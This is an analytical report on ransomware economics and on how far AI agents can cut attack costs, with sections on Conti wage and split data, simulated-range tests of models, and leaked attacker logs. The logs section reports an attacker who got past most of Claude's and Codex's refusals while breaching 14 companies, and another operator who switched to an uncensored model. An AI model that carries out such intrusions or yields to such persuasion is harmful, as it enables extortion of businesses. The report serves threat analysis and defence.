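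Criminals can avoid the tax that cheats impose on trades by dealing repeatedly with people they trust, which is one reason to form a gang. Herley and Florêncio describe a two-tier economy in which organised groups make most of the money and newcomers cheat one another in public. The Black Basta leak is consistent with this account. Flare concludes, in its analysis republished by ChannelE2E, that a substantial part of criminal activity takes place outside forums and public chats.

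An agent might save a newcomer more than wages, because it could do work that the newcomer would otherwise have to buy from strangers, some of whom would cheat their buyers. A member of an established gang has much less to gain in this way.

The argument dates from 2009 and concerns chat channels with almost no reputation system. Later markets had reviews and held payments until delivery. Campobasso and colleagues found that successful forum markets resemble one another more than unsuccessful ones do, which suggests that the right features can support real trade. But rippers still operate, and in 2026 forum scammers were selling access to Claude that they didn't have.

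### Access, negotiators and the group's cut

The prices affiliates paid for network access in 2025 and 2026 are unknown. The median of $8.72 in the dark-web category that included compromised servers is too old, and it covers many things that would be useless against a company. Brokers also charge more for access to larger firms, so a single average would be a poor guide to the price of access to Penfold. The September 2026 campaign gives a rough upper limit for one kind of access. If agents can get into an online shop for $131, including the operator's time, a sensible buyer won't pay much more for access to a similar shop.

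The evidence on how ransomware groups and affiliates divided the money is better, because bitcoin payments are public. Gray and colleagues examined 32 known Conti ransom addresses and found 17 from which the money went straight to two wallets in exact proportions. The group's share ranged from 5% to 40%, and in nine of the 17 it was 20%. At Ryuk, Conti's predecessor, the most common share was 35%. The lower share at Conti fits the British agencies' account of groups reducing their cut to compete for affiliates. The usual split in 2025 and 2026 is unknown, but the groups' share is unlikely to have risen again with more than 120 brands competing.

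Negotiators cost much less. CyberTalk's *Conti ransomware gang has employee of the month program* (2022) reports a commission of 0.5% to 1% of paid ransoms. That is $5,000 to $10,000 on a $1 million ransom, but only $60 to $120 on Penfold's $12,000, or about a day's pay at Conti's average wage. A negotiator would need 15 to 30 victims like Penfold a month to earn that average. Large gangs had little reason to target small firms even when the break-in was easy, but cheap automated negotiation could change that.

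The group's cut matters more to the Penfold calculation, which has not included it so far. With a 20% cut, the smallest ransom that covers a $4,200 attempt rises from $13,889 to $17,361. The table below compares the original guess that labour was 40% of the cost with Conti's 70%, on the assumption that agents remove nine tenths of the labour in both cases.

| | Labour 40% of cost | Labour 70% of cost |
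|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt with agents | $2,688 | $1,554 |
| Smallest ransom that breaks even, 20% cut | $11,111 | $6,424 |
| Expected profit from a $12,000 victim, 20% cut | $215 | $1,349 |
| Expected profit from a $12,000 victim, 40% cut | –$511 | $623 |

If labour is 40% of costs, as originally assumed, Penfold is barely worth attacking even with agents, and the attack would lose money if the ransomware group took a large cut. At 70%, Penfold is a reasonable target. The 70% figure comes from a whole company's spending, including years of software development, and an affiliate who rents the software and buys access pays for less labour directly. But the price of access mostly covers somebody else's labour, which agents can also make cheaper. The true labour share for a single attempt is probably between 40% and 70%.

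Agents save little per hour when they replace workers paid as badly as Conti's. Those wages averaged $1,806 a month, or about $11 an hour, so the 23 hours that a successful break-in took in September 2026 would have cost about $250 in wages. Agents did it for around $50, about a fifth as much.

Affiliates were the exception, because they earned a share of the ransom instead of a wage. When Conti kept 20% of a $1 million payment, the affiliate got $800,000. Part of that compensated the affiliate for risk and failed attempts, but it was far more than any salary in the chats. If agents could replace affiliates, a ransomware group would save much more than anything in Mango's budget.

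| Cost | Known range | Source | How far agents could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Unknown for 2025–26; median $8.72 for a broad category that included compromised servers, 2011–17 | Van Wegberg and colleagues | Partly. Agents can break into weak targets themselves |
| Routine coding and testing | $1,000–$2,000 a month per person, 2020–22 | Krebs on Security | Mostly |
| Better coders | $5,000–$10,000 a month, 2021 | Krebs on Security | Partly. Someone may still have to judge the results |
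| Work inside the victim's network | Wages unknown; affiliates kept 60–95% of the ransom at Conti | Gray and colleagues | Uncertain, and the largest possible saving |
| Tools | Median of about $5 for listed malware; $84,000 a month asked for a private loader | Van Wegberg and colleagues; Security Affairs | Partly. Agents can write and rebuild tools |
| Servers and subscriptions | $960 for one two-week round of renewals | Krebs on Security | The upkeep, but not the bills |
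| Ransomware group's cut | 5–40% at Conti, most often 20%; unknown for 2025–26 | Gray and colleagues | Little, while affiliates still need the group's name and website |
| Negotiation | 0.5–1% of paid ransoms | CyberTalk | Mostly, for small victims |
| Turning the proceeds into cash | 8–50% of the value, asking prices from 2008; current fees unknown | Herley and Florêncio | Very little |
| Recruitment and management | At least $1.2 million to one Conti manager; the rest unknown | Gray and colleagues | Partly. A smaller staff needs fewer managers |
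| Protection from the police | Unknown | *Black Basta exposed* | Not at all |

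## What agents can do after a break-in, and how often they fail

A ransomware group would save the most by replacing its affiliates, if agents can do the affiliates' work inside victims' networks. The evidence on whether agents can do this comes from records that careless criminals left behind and from tests on simulated networks. The two sources disagree, partly because most of the records involve older models than the latest tests do.

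### Fourteen companies and ten refusals

The best record of a low-skilled attacker at work comes from somebody else's server, where he had put his agents. The owner noticed the intrusion, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to OALABS, a group of security researchers. Help Net Security reports in *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* that the directory held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and that the attacker had broken into at least 14 companies.

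The attacker's instructions were often short and vague. Claude worked out which of a target's systems might be vulnerable, wrote the programs to exploit them, checked that the access worked and collected data and passwords. After each success, it drafted a report estimating what the data was worth. The researchers concluded that the attacker didn't need to be an expert, and he didn't behave like one. He asked Claude to improve a CV that included his full name and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to it.

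The models' safeguards barely slowed him down. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* counts nine refusals by Claude and one by Codex, at most one for every hundred sessions, and he got past most of them. The models refused most often when he asked how to make money from what he had stolen, though he eventually got a list of suggestions. Such requests most clearly distinguish a criminal from a legitimate tester, who also breaks into companies but has no reason to sell their data. The researchers also ran into several refusals while using Claude to build a tool for reading his logs.

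Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything, though he could have sold data or negotiated with victims on another machine. The lack of confirmed earnings is consistent with the sceptics' view that the technical work was never the hardest part of the business.

It is also unclear how often his agents failed, because the number of companies he attacked is unknown. Dividing the sessions by the breaches gives about 70 sessions per company, but a session could be a quick question or a long attack, and a breach could mean one server or a whole network.

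He also wasn't a complete beginner. He had stolen his copy of Claude from a software developer's server, which he compromised on 2 February 2026, and he kept archives of other stolen installations. Claude helped with at least some of this, but he had evidently picked up an intruder's habits by then. His case is still the strongest evidence that agents can supply knowledge an attacker lacks. The models he used were at least a generation behind the best of the time, so someone like him could probably do more with newer ones if their safeguards were no better.

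### What skilled users got from the same tools

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of many attackers' AI chat logs. Programs such as Claude Code and Codex keep a history of their users' requests, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed these histories online. Talos concluded that what people achieve with AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Unskilled users got programs that more or less worked but couldn't improve them, while skilled users built things the researchers had not thought possible.

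The least skilled operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions and wanted a tool for taking websites offline. The model produced a basic version, which the operator didn't understand and couldn't fix. By then the model's output had begun to include objections, and much of the rest of the record consists of those objections and the operator's arguments against them.

A junior-to-intermediate security tester had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords against a website's ordinary login, and none of them worked. A Chinese-speaking operator's agent took more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. It found recordings from live surveillance cameras that it could reach without an account, but when the operator told it to take over a server, it failed and logged the failure.

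A French-speaking operator who knew servers fairly well but was a weaker programmer used AI to build a system for collecting passwords and keys from vulnerable websites. The operator gave it a list of 9,180 machines, and it collected files from 54 of them, or 0.6%. The mass campaign of September 2026 got into about one site in twelve, but the two rates aren't really comparable because the French-speaking operator's list included any machine that seemed to run certain software. A low success rate also matters little when software can try thousands of machines automatically. Some of the system's features did not work as advertised, but it still produced 138 working sets of mail-server credentials.

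The most capable system, Hephaestus, handled every step from finding a victim to securing lasting access, and needed no help from its operators while it ran. It used more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, and compromised a series of targets over several months, mostly in Southeast Asia. Its agents seem to have succeeded at post-exploitation, but whoever wrote the procedures understood intrusion well, as did whoever wrote the files of know-how that Gambit recovered. Talos also couldn't always tell criminals from paid testers, whose tools look much the same.

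Talos found its clearest evidence of income in the case of a Turkish-speaking operator who mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, up to 582 at once, and received payments in a wallet. The operator used AI constantly to maintain servers, but Talos could not connect AI to the mining tools, so the operator may have earned this money without its help. The operator also planned a team of AI workers that would take orders by phone message, but Talos found no sign that it ever ran.

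Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view from Talos, writing that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it. Both could be right, because Talos could read a novice's confused requests to an agent, while a victim sees only the finished attack, which the agent may have carried out quite well.

The comparison between novices and experts is rough because the attackers used different models against different targets. The OALABS attacker breached at least 14 companies over an unknown number of weeks. The operator in Gambit's case, who had intermediate skill, breached at least 27 in six days. The difference may be due to skill, but it could also be due to newer models, better supporting software or easier targets.

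The bias towards careless operators also distorts the comparison. Careful criminals can delete their records or keep everything on machines they control. If one novice in ten exposes his logs and one expert in a hundred does, equal numbers of novices and experts will produce ten exposed novice logs for every expert one. The exposed logs therefore probably make the typical AI-using intruder look less competent than he is, and they may not include the best work at all.

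### Zero Energy

Controlled tests avoid this problem, since the testers choose the target and keep all the records. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

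In April 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the network, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the network in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

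Doubling the success rate on a long task requires a smaller improvement than it seems. Suppose an agent has the same chance of completing each step and a single failure ends the attempt:

$$0.963^{32} \approx 0.30 \qquad\qquad 0.984^{32} \approx 0.60$$

In a model where any failed step ends the intrusion, raising the success rate of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the number of completed intrusions. The model is too simple, because real agents can go back and try something else, but it helps explain how agents went within months from rarely finishing an intrusion to finishing most of them.

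Those scores are now out of date. Both networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access already gained. AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the American security company SpecterOps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research systems. The company had security software on its machines, protected internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and no deliberately planted way in. The agents started with a network connection and no passwords, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

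*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

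The agent succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. An agent that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. Even 78% would be a very good record against a network that specialists had spent months securing.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, the same as Conti paid its average employee, who could not have done this work.

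$168 also happens to be what the Penfold Tiles example allowed for labour, on the assumption that agents had taken over 90% of it. Zero Energy suggests that this assumption was not wildly optimistic for the work inside a network, although $168 excludes the operator's own time and the cost of failed attempts elsewhere.

AISI lists many caveats, some of them serious. It tested the models with their safeguards off, whereas a criminal using the public versions could expect refusals, monitoring and perhaps a ban. The network had automatic security software but no security team to respond. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. Zorz reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. That mistake weakens Zero Energy as a test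 of getting in much more than as a test of what an intruder can do afterwards.

Zero Energy differed from real networks. It was small, had no users and kept everything on its own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services, which might defeat an agent that did well here. It also had none of the forgotten accounts and ageing systems that build up in a real company and usually help intruders.

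AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but its test is relevant to the dispute about novices because the agents received a goal and no advice. If an agent needs only a goal, an expert can add little while it works. Talos based its conclusion about skill on logs that predate both successful models, so that conclusion may already be out of date for work inside a network. But a novice can't simply rent GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, and still has to choose victims and get paid.

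### The same agents on other networks

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but it did less well on a set of attack scenarios described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In each scenario, a model must carry out a whole operation from start to finish. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra on these scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded on Zero Energy.

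An average success rate can combine failures that an agent could overcome by retrying with failures that it could not. If an agent has a 30% chance against a given network and can start afresh each time, five attempts give it an 83% chance of at least one success. But if the network contains an obstacle the agent cannot overcome, as Zero Energy seems to have done for GPT-5.6 Sol, more attempts only increase the cost. Such obstacles matter less to a commodity intruder, who can move on to other victims, than to a spy who needs one particular target.

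*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems in eight simulated networks with 156 internal machines. Some networks had defences such as antivirus software and honeypots, which are decoys meant to expose intruders. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, completed 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks. The agents' results varied between runs, and they lost track of what they were doing in long sequences of steps, fell for honeypots and left signs that a defender could notice. The percentage is out of date because GPT-5.5 has since had several successors, but the later tests with perfect scores had no defenders to notice such mistakes.

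The same experiment offers some indirect evidence on how much expertise helps. When Liu and colleagues gave the agents a map of the network and hints about its flaws, the best system's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. On a separate task, breaking into websites, hints doubled the rate from 16.1% to 33.0%. A knowledgeable operator might supply some of this guidance, which would support Talos's conclusion. But the hints came from people who already knew the answers, so these gains are an upper limit on what most experts could add.

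One result comes from a real network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites ARTEMIS, a team of agents that tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. This is better evidence than any simulation that agents can cope with a large, untidy network. But finding weaknesses in an authorised test is easier than taking over a company that would throw the intruder out.

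Agents also fail because of ordinary technical faults. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments on a commercial training network with 15 machines, eight of ten runs with Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because connections dropped or tools hung. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, capturing 14 of 27 flags (files planted to prove how far an attacker has got) in about eight hours. One run reached 19, but the agent had looked up published solutions, which don't exist for Penfold's network.

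### Models that anyone can download

The further open-weight models lag behind commercial ones, the more a criminal gives up by choosing one. The broadest comparison is *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, which tested 18 models against a defended company network in August. Each model controlled an attacking machine without any supporting software. Booz Allen scored the actions recorded in the network's logs and ignored the model's own claims.

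The overall score gave Claude Mythos 80, Kimi K3 38, GLM-5.2 37 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 23. The last three are Chinese and come from model families whose developers have released open weights. But half of that score measures the ability to find flaws in software, which most commodity intruders don't need. The other half measures how far a model got in an intrusion:

| Model | Intrusion score | Furthest stage reached |
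|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 86 | Full control of the network |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | Moving between machines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | Stealing credentials |
| GLM-5.2 | 47 | Full control of the network |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | Moving between machines |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | Moving between machines |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 19 | First access |

Mythos did far better than every other model. With a stolen employee password, it gained administrator control every time, and it was the only model to take over the network without one. Among the other models, the gap between commercial and Chinese models was small. GLM-5.2 scored only six points less than GPT-5.6 Sol and got further on its best attempt. But GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every run on Zero Energy, so the open-weight models of August would probably have failed there too.

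Some of the commercial models may also have scored poorly because they refused tasks. Booz Allen found that a general OpenAI model declined a task that the model's security version carried out. An open-weight model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a more capable commercial one. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking operator who spent a lot of time trying to persuade a mainstream model to attack small apps, then switched to an uncensored one that did so quickly. In at least one case, the operator's agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. An app like that is a much easier target than a company network.

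Supporting software may matter more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of the 18 with an overall score of 13, but a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness. This is software that gives a model tools and keeps it on task. *Incalmo* (2025) describes an earlier system for helping models attack networks of several machines. Booz Allen hasn't tested the Chinese models with such software, but it suspects that fully capable combinations already exist. Sonnet's improvement is a good reason to take that suspicion seriously, though an open-weight model might not gain as much.

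Booz Allen published its AI threat ranking alongside a product for stopping AI attackers, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The company's forecast that most models will match Mythos within six months could help sell that product, and no test yet supports the forecast. The order of the models is also provisional, since Booz Allen later added newer models and replaced parts of the ranking.

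Models that run on cheap hardware are much weaker. Qwen3.6-35B, one of the smaller models in the table, got no further than first access. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a small model designed to run on an organisation's own equipment. As an attacker, it captured none of 164 flags across eight simulated networks, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67. So a criminal who wants to run a stronger model without a commercial AI provider needs to buy or rent expensive machines, and a rental company could also cut him off.

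### When someone is watching

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared attacks on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. In a network of six machines, Claude Opus 4.6, as the attacker, captured all six flags when there was no defender and none when a single agent defended every machine. In a network of 30 machines, the number it captured fell from 20 to none. Model usage for the defending agent cost under $3 in each case. Defending only one machine hardly helped, because the attacker went through the others.

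These results overstate how well defenders would do in practice, because the defenders had administrators' passwords, knew the layout of the network and, in some experiments, had a 30-minute head start. In the larger network, they won by making every server unreachable, which would stop Penfold from selling tiles. In a more realistic exercise modelled on a company, a defending agent cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed. Those figures are a more plausible estimate of what an active defence can do, though a newer attacker might do better.

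Tests also leave out the price of being caught. In a simulation, an agent that sets off an alarm loses only that run, and the testers can start another. A criminal may lose access he paid for, and the victim may change its passwords and close the way in. Suppose each step of a 32-step intrusion has a 2% chance of alerting someone. The chance that someone notices before the end is:

$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48$$

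An agent that could complete every step would then finish unnoticed only about half the time. One that succeeded in three out of ten attempts couldn't count on getting a second attempt. Working faster helps if the defenders respond slowly, but not if their software blocks the intruder automatically.

Nobody is watching at Penfold at night, so an alarm wouldn't hinder an intruder. The tests without defenders are therefore a fairly good guide to how agents would perform against firms like Penfold, except where those firms use cloud services. They are a poor guide to how agents would perform against a bank with a security team on duty. This means agents are likely to be most reliable against the firms that can pay the least.

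## Whether cheaper intrusion brings criminals more income

An intruder earns nothing from Penfold's network until somebody pays, so more break-ins don't necessarily bring more income. In 2025, ransomware groups claimed about 50% more victims than in 2024 but took in roughly the same amount of money.

Most of that year came before the agents of 2026, so we can't tell from it what agents will do. But criminals have had plenty of cheap access in bank fraud before, and they made surprisingly little money from it.

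### The mule's money

American banks must refund customers when a thief uses a stolen password to take their money. Florêncio and Herley (2011) use this rule in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* to explain why emptying an account is hard. A thief with a password can order a transfer, but the bank can reverse it once the customer complains. The thief needs an irreversible payment, which a password alone rarely authorises. So the thief recruits a mule, who receives the reversible transfer from the victim's account and sends the money on in an irreversible one.

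Suppose the thief moves $5,000 from a customer's account into the mule's. The mule keeps $500 as commission and sends the thief $4,500 in a form no bank can recall. When the customer complains, the bank takes back the $5,000, and the mule loses $4,500. The thief has therefore stolen the mule's money, and has used the customer's password only to get the mule to send it.

Few people would act as a mule twice, which helps explain why recruiting mules was the bottleneck in bank fraud, as the same two researchers had already argued in *Phishing and Money Mules*. This explanation depends on banks having to refund their customers, so it applies less well where a bank can make the customer bear the loss.

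In cryptocurrency extortion, the victim makes the irreversible payment, which is otherwise a money mule's main job. The criminals still have to launder the money, but they don't need to find a new accomplice for every payment or two. Criminals who steal card numbers, however, still need someone to turn each card into cash.

The supply of money mules put a fixed ceiling on income from bank fraud, so cheaper passwords couldn't raise it. The limit on extortion is now victims' willingness to pay. If a quarter of victims pay, twice as many victims means twice as many payments, as long as the share stays at a quarter. Cheaper intrusion can therefore raise income from extortion, unless victims become less willing to pay, or pay less, as their number grows.

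### Five thefts by CL0P

Data extortion relies only on the threat to publish stolen files. It seems ideal for an attacker who wants many victims, because the attacker does not have to encrypt each network or help the victim decrypt it afterwards. The ransomware gang CL0P has done this on a large scale since 2021, each time using a previously unknown flaw in a product that many organisations use to store or transfer data.

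In *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, estimates how CL0P fared. The last column is the product of Coveware's estimates.

| Product attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | over 100 | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
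| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | hundreds | among the lowest of the five | unknown |

The MOVEit theft affected roughly 20 times as many organisations as the GoAnywhere theft a few months earlier, but produced only two or three times as many payers. This is partly because the MOVEit total includes organisations affected indirectly, which may have had little to hide. The Cleo data wasn't very sensitive either. Very few victims of the Oracle theft even replied to CL0P, which is harder to explain because the data was often sensitive and victims generally couldn't work out what the group had taken. Coveware's figures come only from its own cases, but the decline is too large to be explained by which victims hired it.

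Victims have learned that when they pay criminals to delete stolen data, nobody can check that it was deleted. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a similar case at Klue, a company whose customers lost sales records to thieves in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of it. Paying also doesn't release a firm from its legal duty to report the breach.

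A cheap attack that only steals data is easier to repeat than one that encrypts systems, but it is harder to get the victim to pay. If an affiliate encrypts Penfold's order system, Penfold may pay so that it can start selling tiles again. If the affiliate only copies the customer list, Penfold would be paying a stranger not to release it.

Some data thieves still make a lot of money. In the spring of 2026, the Silent Ransom Group won large payments from law firms by threatening to publish confidential client records. Its members phoned victims while posing as IT support and sometimes walked into law offices, methods that were the opposite of cheap mass intrusion. The group succeeded by choosing victims with unusually damaging secrets and putting a lot of human effort into each one.

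### Counting victims and payments

The best figures on total income come from Chainalysis, a company that follows cryptocurrency through its public records. Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, traced just over $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, about 1% more than its first estimate of $813 million for 2024. It has since raised the 2024 figure to $892 million because it keeps finding payments long after it publishes, so comparing the 2025 estimate with the revised figure gives a misleading fall of 8%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million. These totals are probably all too low, because the company can't see payments to addresses it hasn't yet connected with criminals.

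The number of victims comes from leak sites, where criminals name the organisations they say they have attacked. There were nearly 8,000 such listings in 2025, according to Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*. The third quarter of 2026 set a record by three separate counts:

- 2,830 victims, counted by the security company Check Point and reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*
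- 2,760, counted by the security company GuidePoint and reported by Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*
- 2,627, counted by the research site Comparitech and reported by Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*

At that pace, a full year would have between 10,500 and 11,300 victims. The three counts agree fairly closely, but they all depend on lists that criminals write. Arete, a company that investigates attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups padded their sites in 2025 by reposting old victims or copying names from other groups. The lists may also leave out victims who paid before anyone named them.

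Chainalysis puts the share of victims who paid in 2025 at about 28%, but that may be too high if criminals don't list every victim who pays. If the 28% is payments divided by the 8,000 listed victims, there were about 2,240 payments. If none of those payers were listed, there were about 10,240 victims in total, and only about 22% of them paid.

Companies that work for victims see who paid, but only among their own clients. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations that quarter, and about six clients paid. With so few cases, the underlying payment rate could be from about 8% to 40%. A year earlier, about nine of 18 clients paid. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000 over that year, but the total fell from about $2.2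 million to $1.9 million, even though GuidePoint had 61% more cases.

Surveys find much higher payment rates. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been ransomware victims, found that 48% of the organisations whose data was encrypted paid the ransom. The *Ransomware Risk Report* from Semperis, which sells security for login systems, found that 59% of victims paid.

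| Source | Whose payments | Share that paid | Size of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | All that it could trace, 2025 | about 28% | median $59,556 |
| Coveware | Its clients, third quarter of 2026 | just over 20% | median $400,000 |
| GuidePoint, from Hinton | Its clients, third quarter of 2026 | just under 21% | average $321,000 |
| Sophos | Surveyed victims with encrypted data, 2026 | 48% | median $769,000 |
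| Semperis | Surveyed victims, 2026 | 59% | not comparable |

Much of the gap in the third column comes from counting organisations instead of attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 69% of the organisations Semperis surveyed had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year. If those organisations had three attacks each, the others had one, and victims paid in a quarter of attacks, about 48% of the organisations would have paid at least once. Sophos also counts only victims whose data was encrypted, who have more reason to pay than victims of data theft.

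The payments vary mainly because the victims differ in size. Half of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026 involved organisations with more than 750 employees, while Chainalysis can trace a payment from a firm of any size. Penfold, which has thirty employees, is much closer to the Chainalysis median than to the other figures.

Coveware's quarterly figures also fluctuate widely. The median payment it reported rose from $150,000 to $400,000 in three months, while the average fell by 45%. The percentages it published for the second quarter would all fit a sample of 99 cases. If the sample was that size, that quarter's median was based on about twenty payments, and a few unusual victims could easily have changed it.

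The trend in the share of victims who pay is less certain than its current level. In Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the Chainalysis rate falls from 63.8% in 2024 to less than half that in 2025. A different report, summarised in Financier Worldwide's *Ransomware continues to pose biggest cyber threat*, shows the rate rising from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. The two sources are close for 2025 but far apart for 2024. Verizon's yearly study of breaches found that 31% paid, according to Trent (2026) in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*. A rate of 20% to 30% per attack fits most of the evidence and is about half the 56% used in the earlier calculations for Penfold.

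### "AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks"

These figures would be better evidence about agents if anyone knew how many of the attacks involved agents. An apparent answer, the 84% in CBS News' October 2026 article *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, comes from the same Semperis survey. For that survey, the polling company Censuswide asked 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries about their experiences.

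THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) gives the most careful account of the survey, which included only organisations whose business ransomware had disrupted. The headline figure of 84% combines the 40% who reported an "AI-based" attack with the 44% who said attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI agents or systems. These answers bear on two different arguments, one about criminals' tools and the other about victims' weaknesses.

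The 84% is also a share of respondents, although the headline and Semperis's web page both call it a share of attacks. If each respondent had suffered three attacks and answered yes when any of them involved AI, 84% would have answered yes even if only about 46% of attacks involved AI.

The respondents also may not have known whether an attack used AI. A victim sees a convincing email or an intruder moving quickly, but rarely sees what software the intruder is using. An attack might count as AI-based whether the criminal asked a chatbot to correct the grammar in one email or had agents carry out the whole intrusion.

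Other studies give lower figures, mostly because they define AI's role more narrowly. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 65% of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective, mainly through phishing and impersonation (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, told Greenberg that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it (*AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*). IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers ransomware and other breaches at 602 organisations.

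By contrast, the security company Bitdefender described an attack on European schools in November 2026 in which a person and an agent shared the work. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, calls it the first such case the company had investigated. If agents had been carrying out most ransomware intrusions by the middle of 2026, a large security company would surely have investigated one before November. The 84% figure is reasonable evidence that many victims believe AI played some part, but it is almost useless as a measure of how many intrusions agents perform.

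In the same Semperis survey, the share of victims who paid fell to 59%, from 69% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. Semperis changed how it chose its sample this year, so the size of the fall is doubtful, but nothing in the survey suggests that AI was getting more victims to pay.

### Crowding

When intrusion becomes cheaper, criminals compete harder to sell what they obtain. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures Chainalysis quotes from Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors the trade. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply caused by automation, AI-assisted tools and huge numbers of stolen passwords. However, much of the cheap access is of limited use, and access with full administrative control still sells at a premium. The average may have fallen partly because the typical access on offer got worse.

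Cheaper access is bad for brokers but good for affiliates, though not by much. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware groups received. Even if every access had been free, the saving would hardly have changed the groups' profits. (Some affiliates also break in for themselves, and that cost doesn't appear in the $14 million.)

The more important effect is that victims will pay less. Coveware reports that thieves often steal the same customer data more than once in a year. A victim gains little by paying one thief not to release the data if another has a copy, so each theft lowers the value of the next, even if nobody sells the data.

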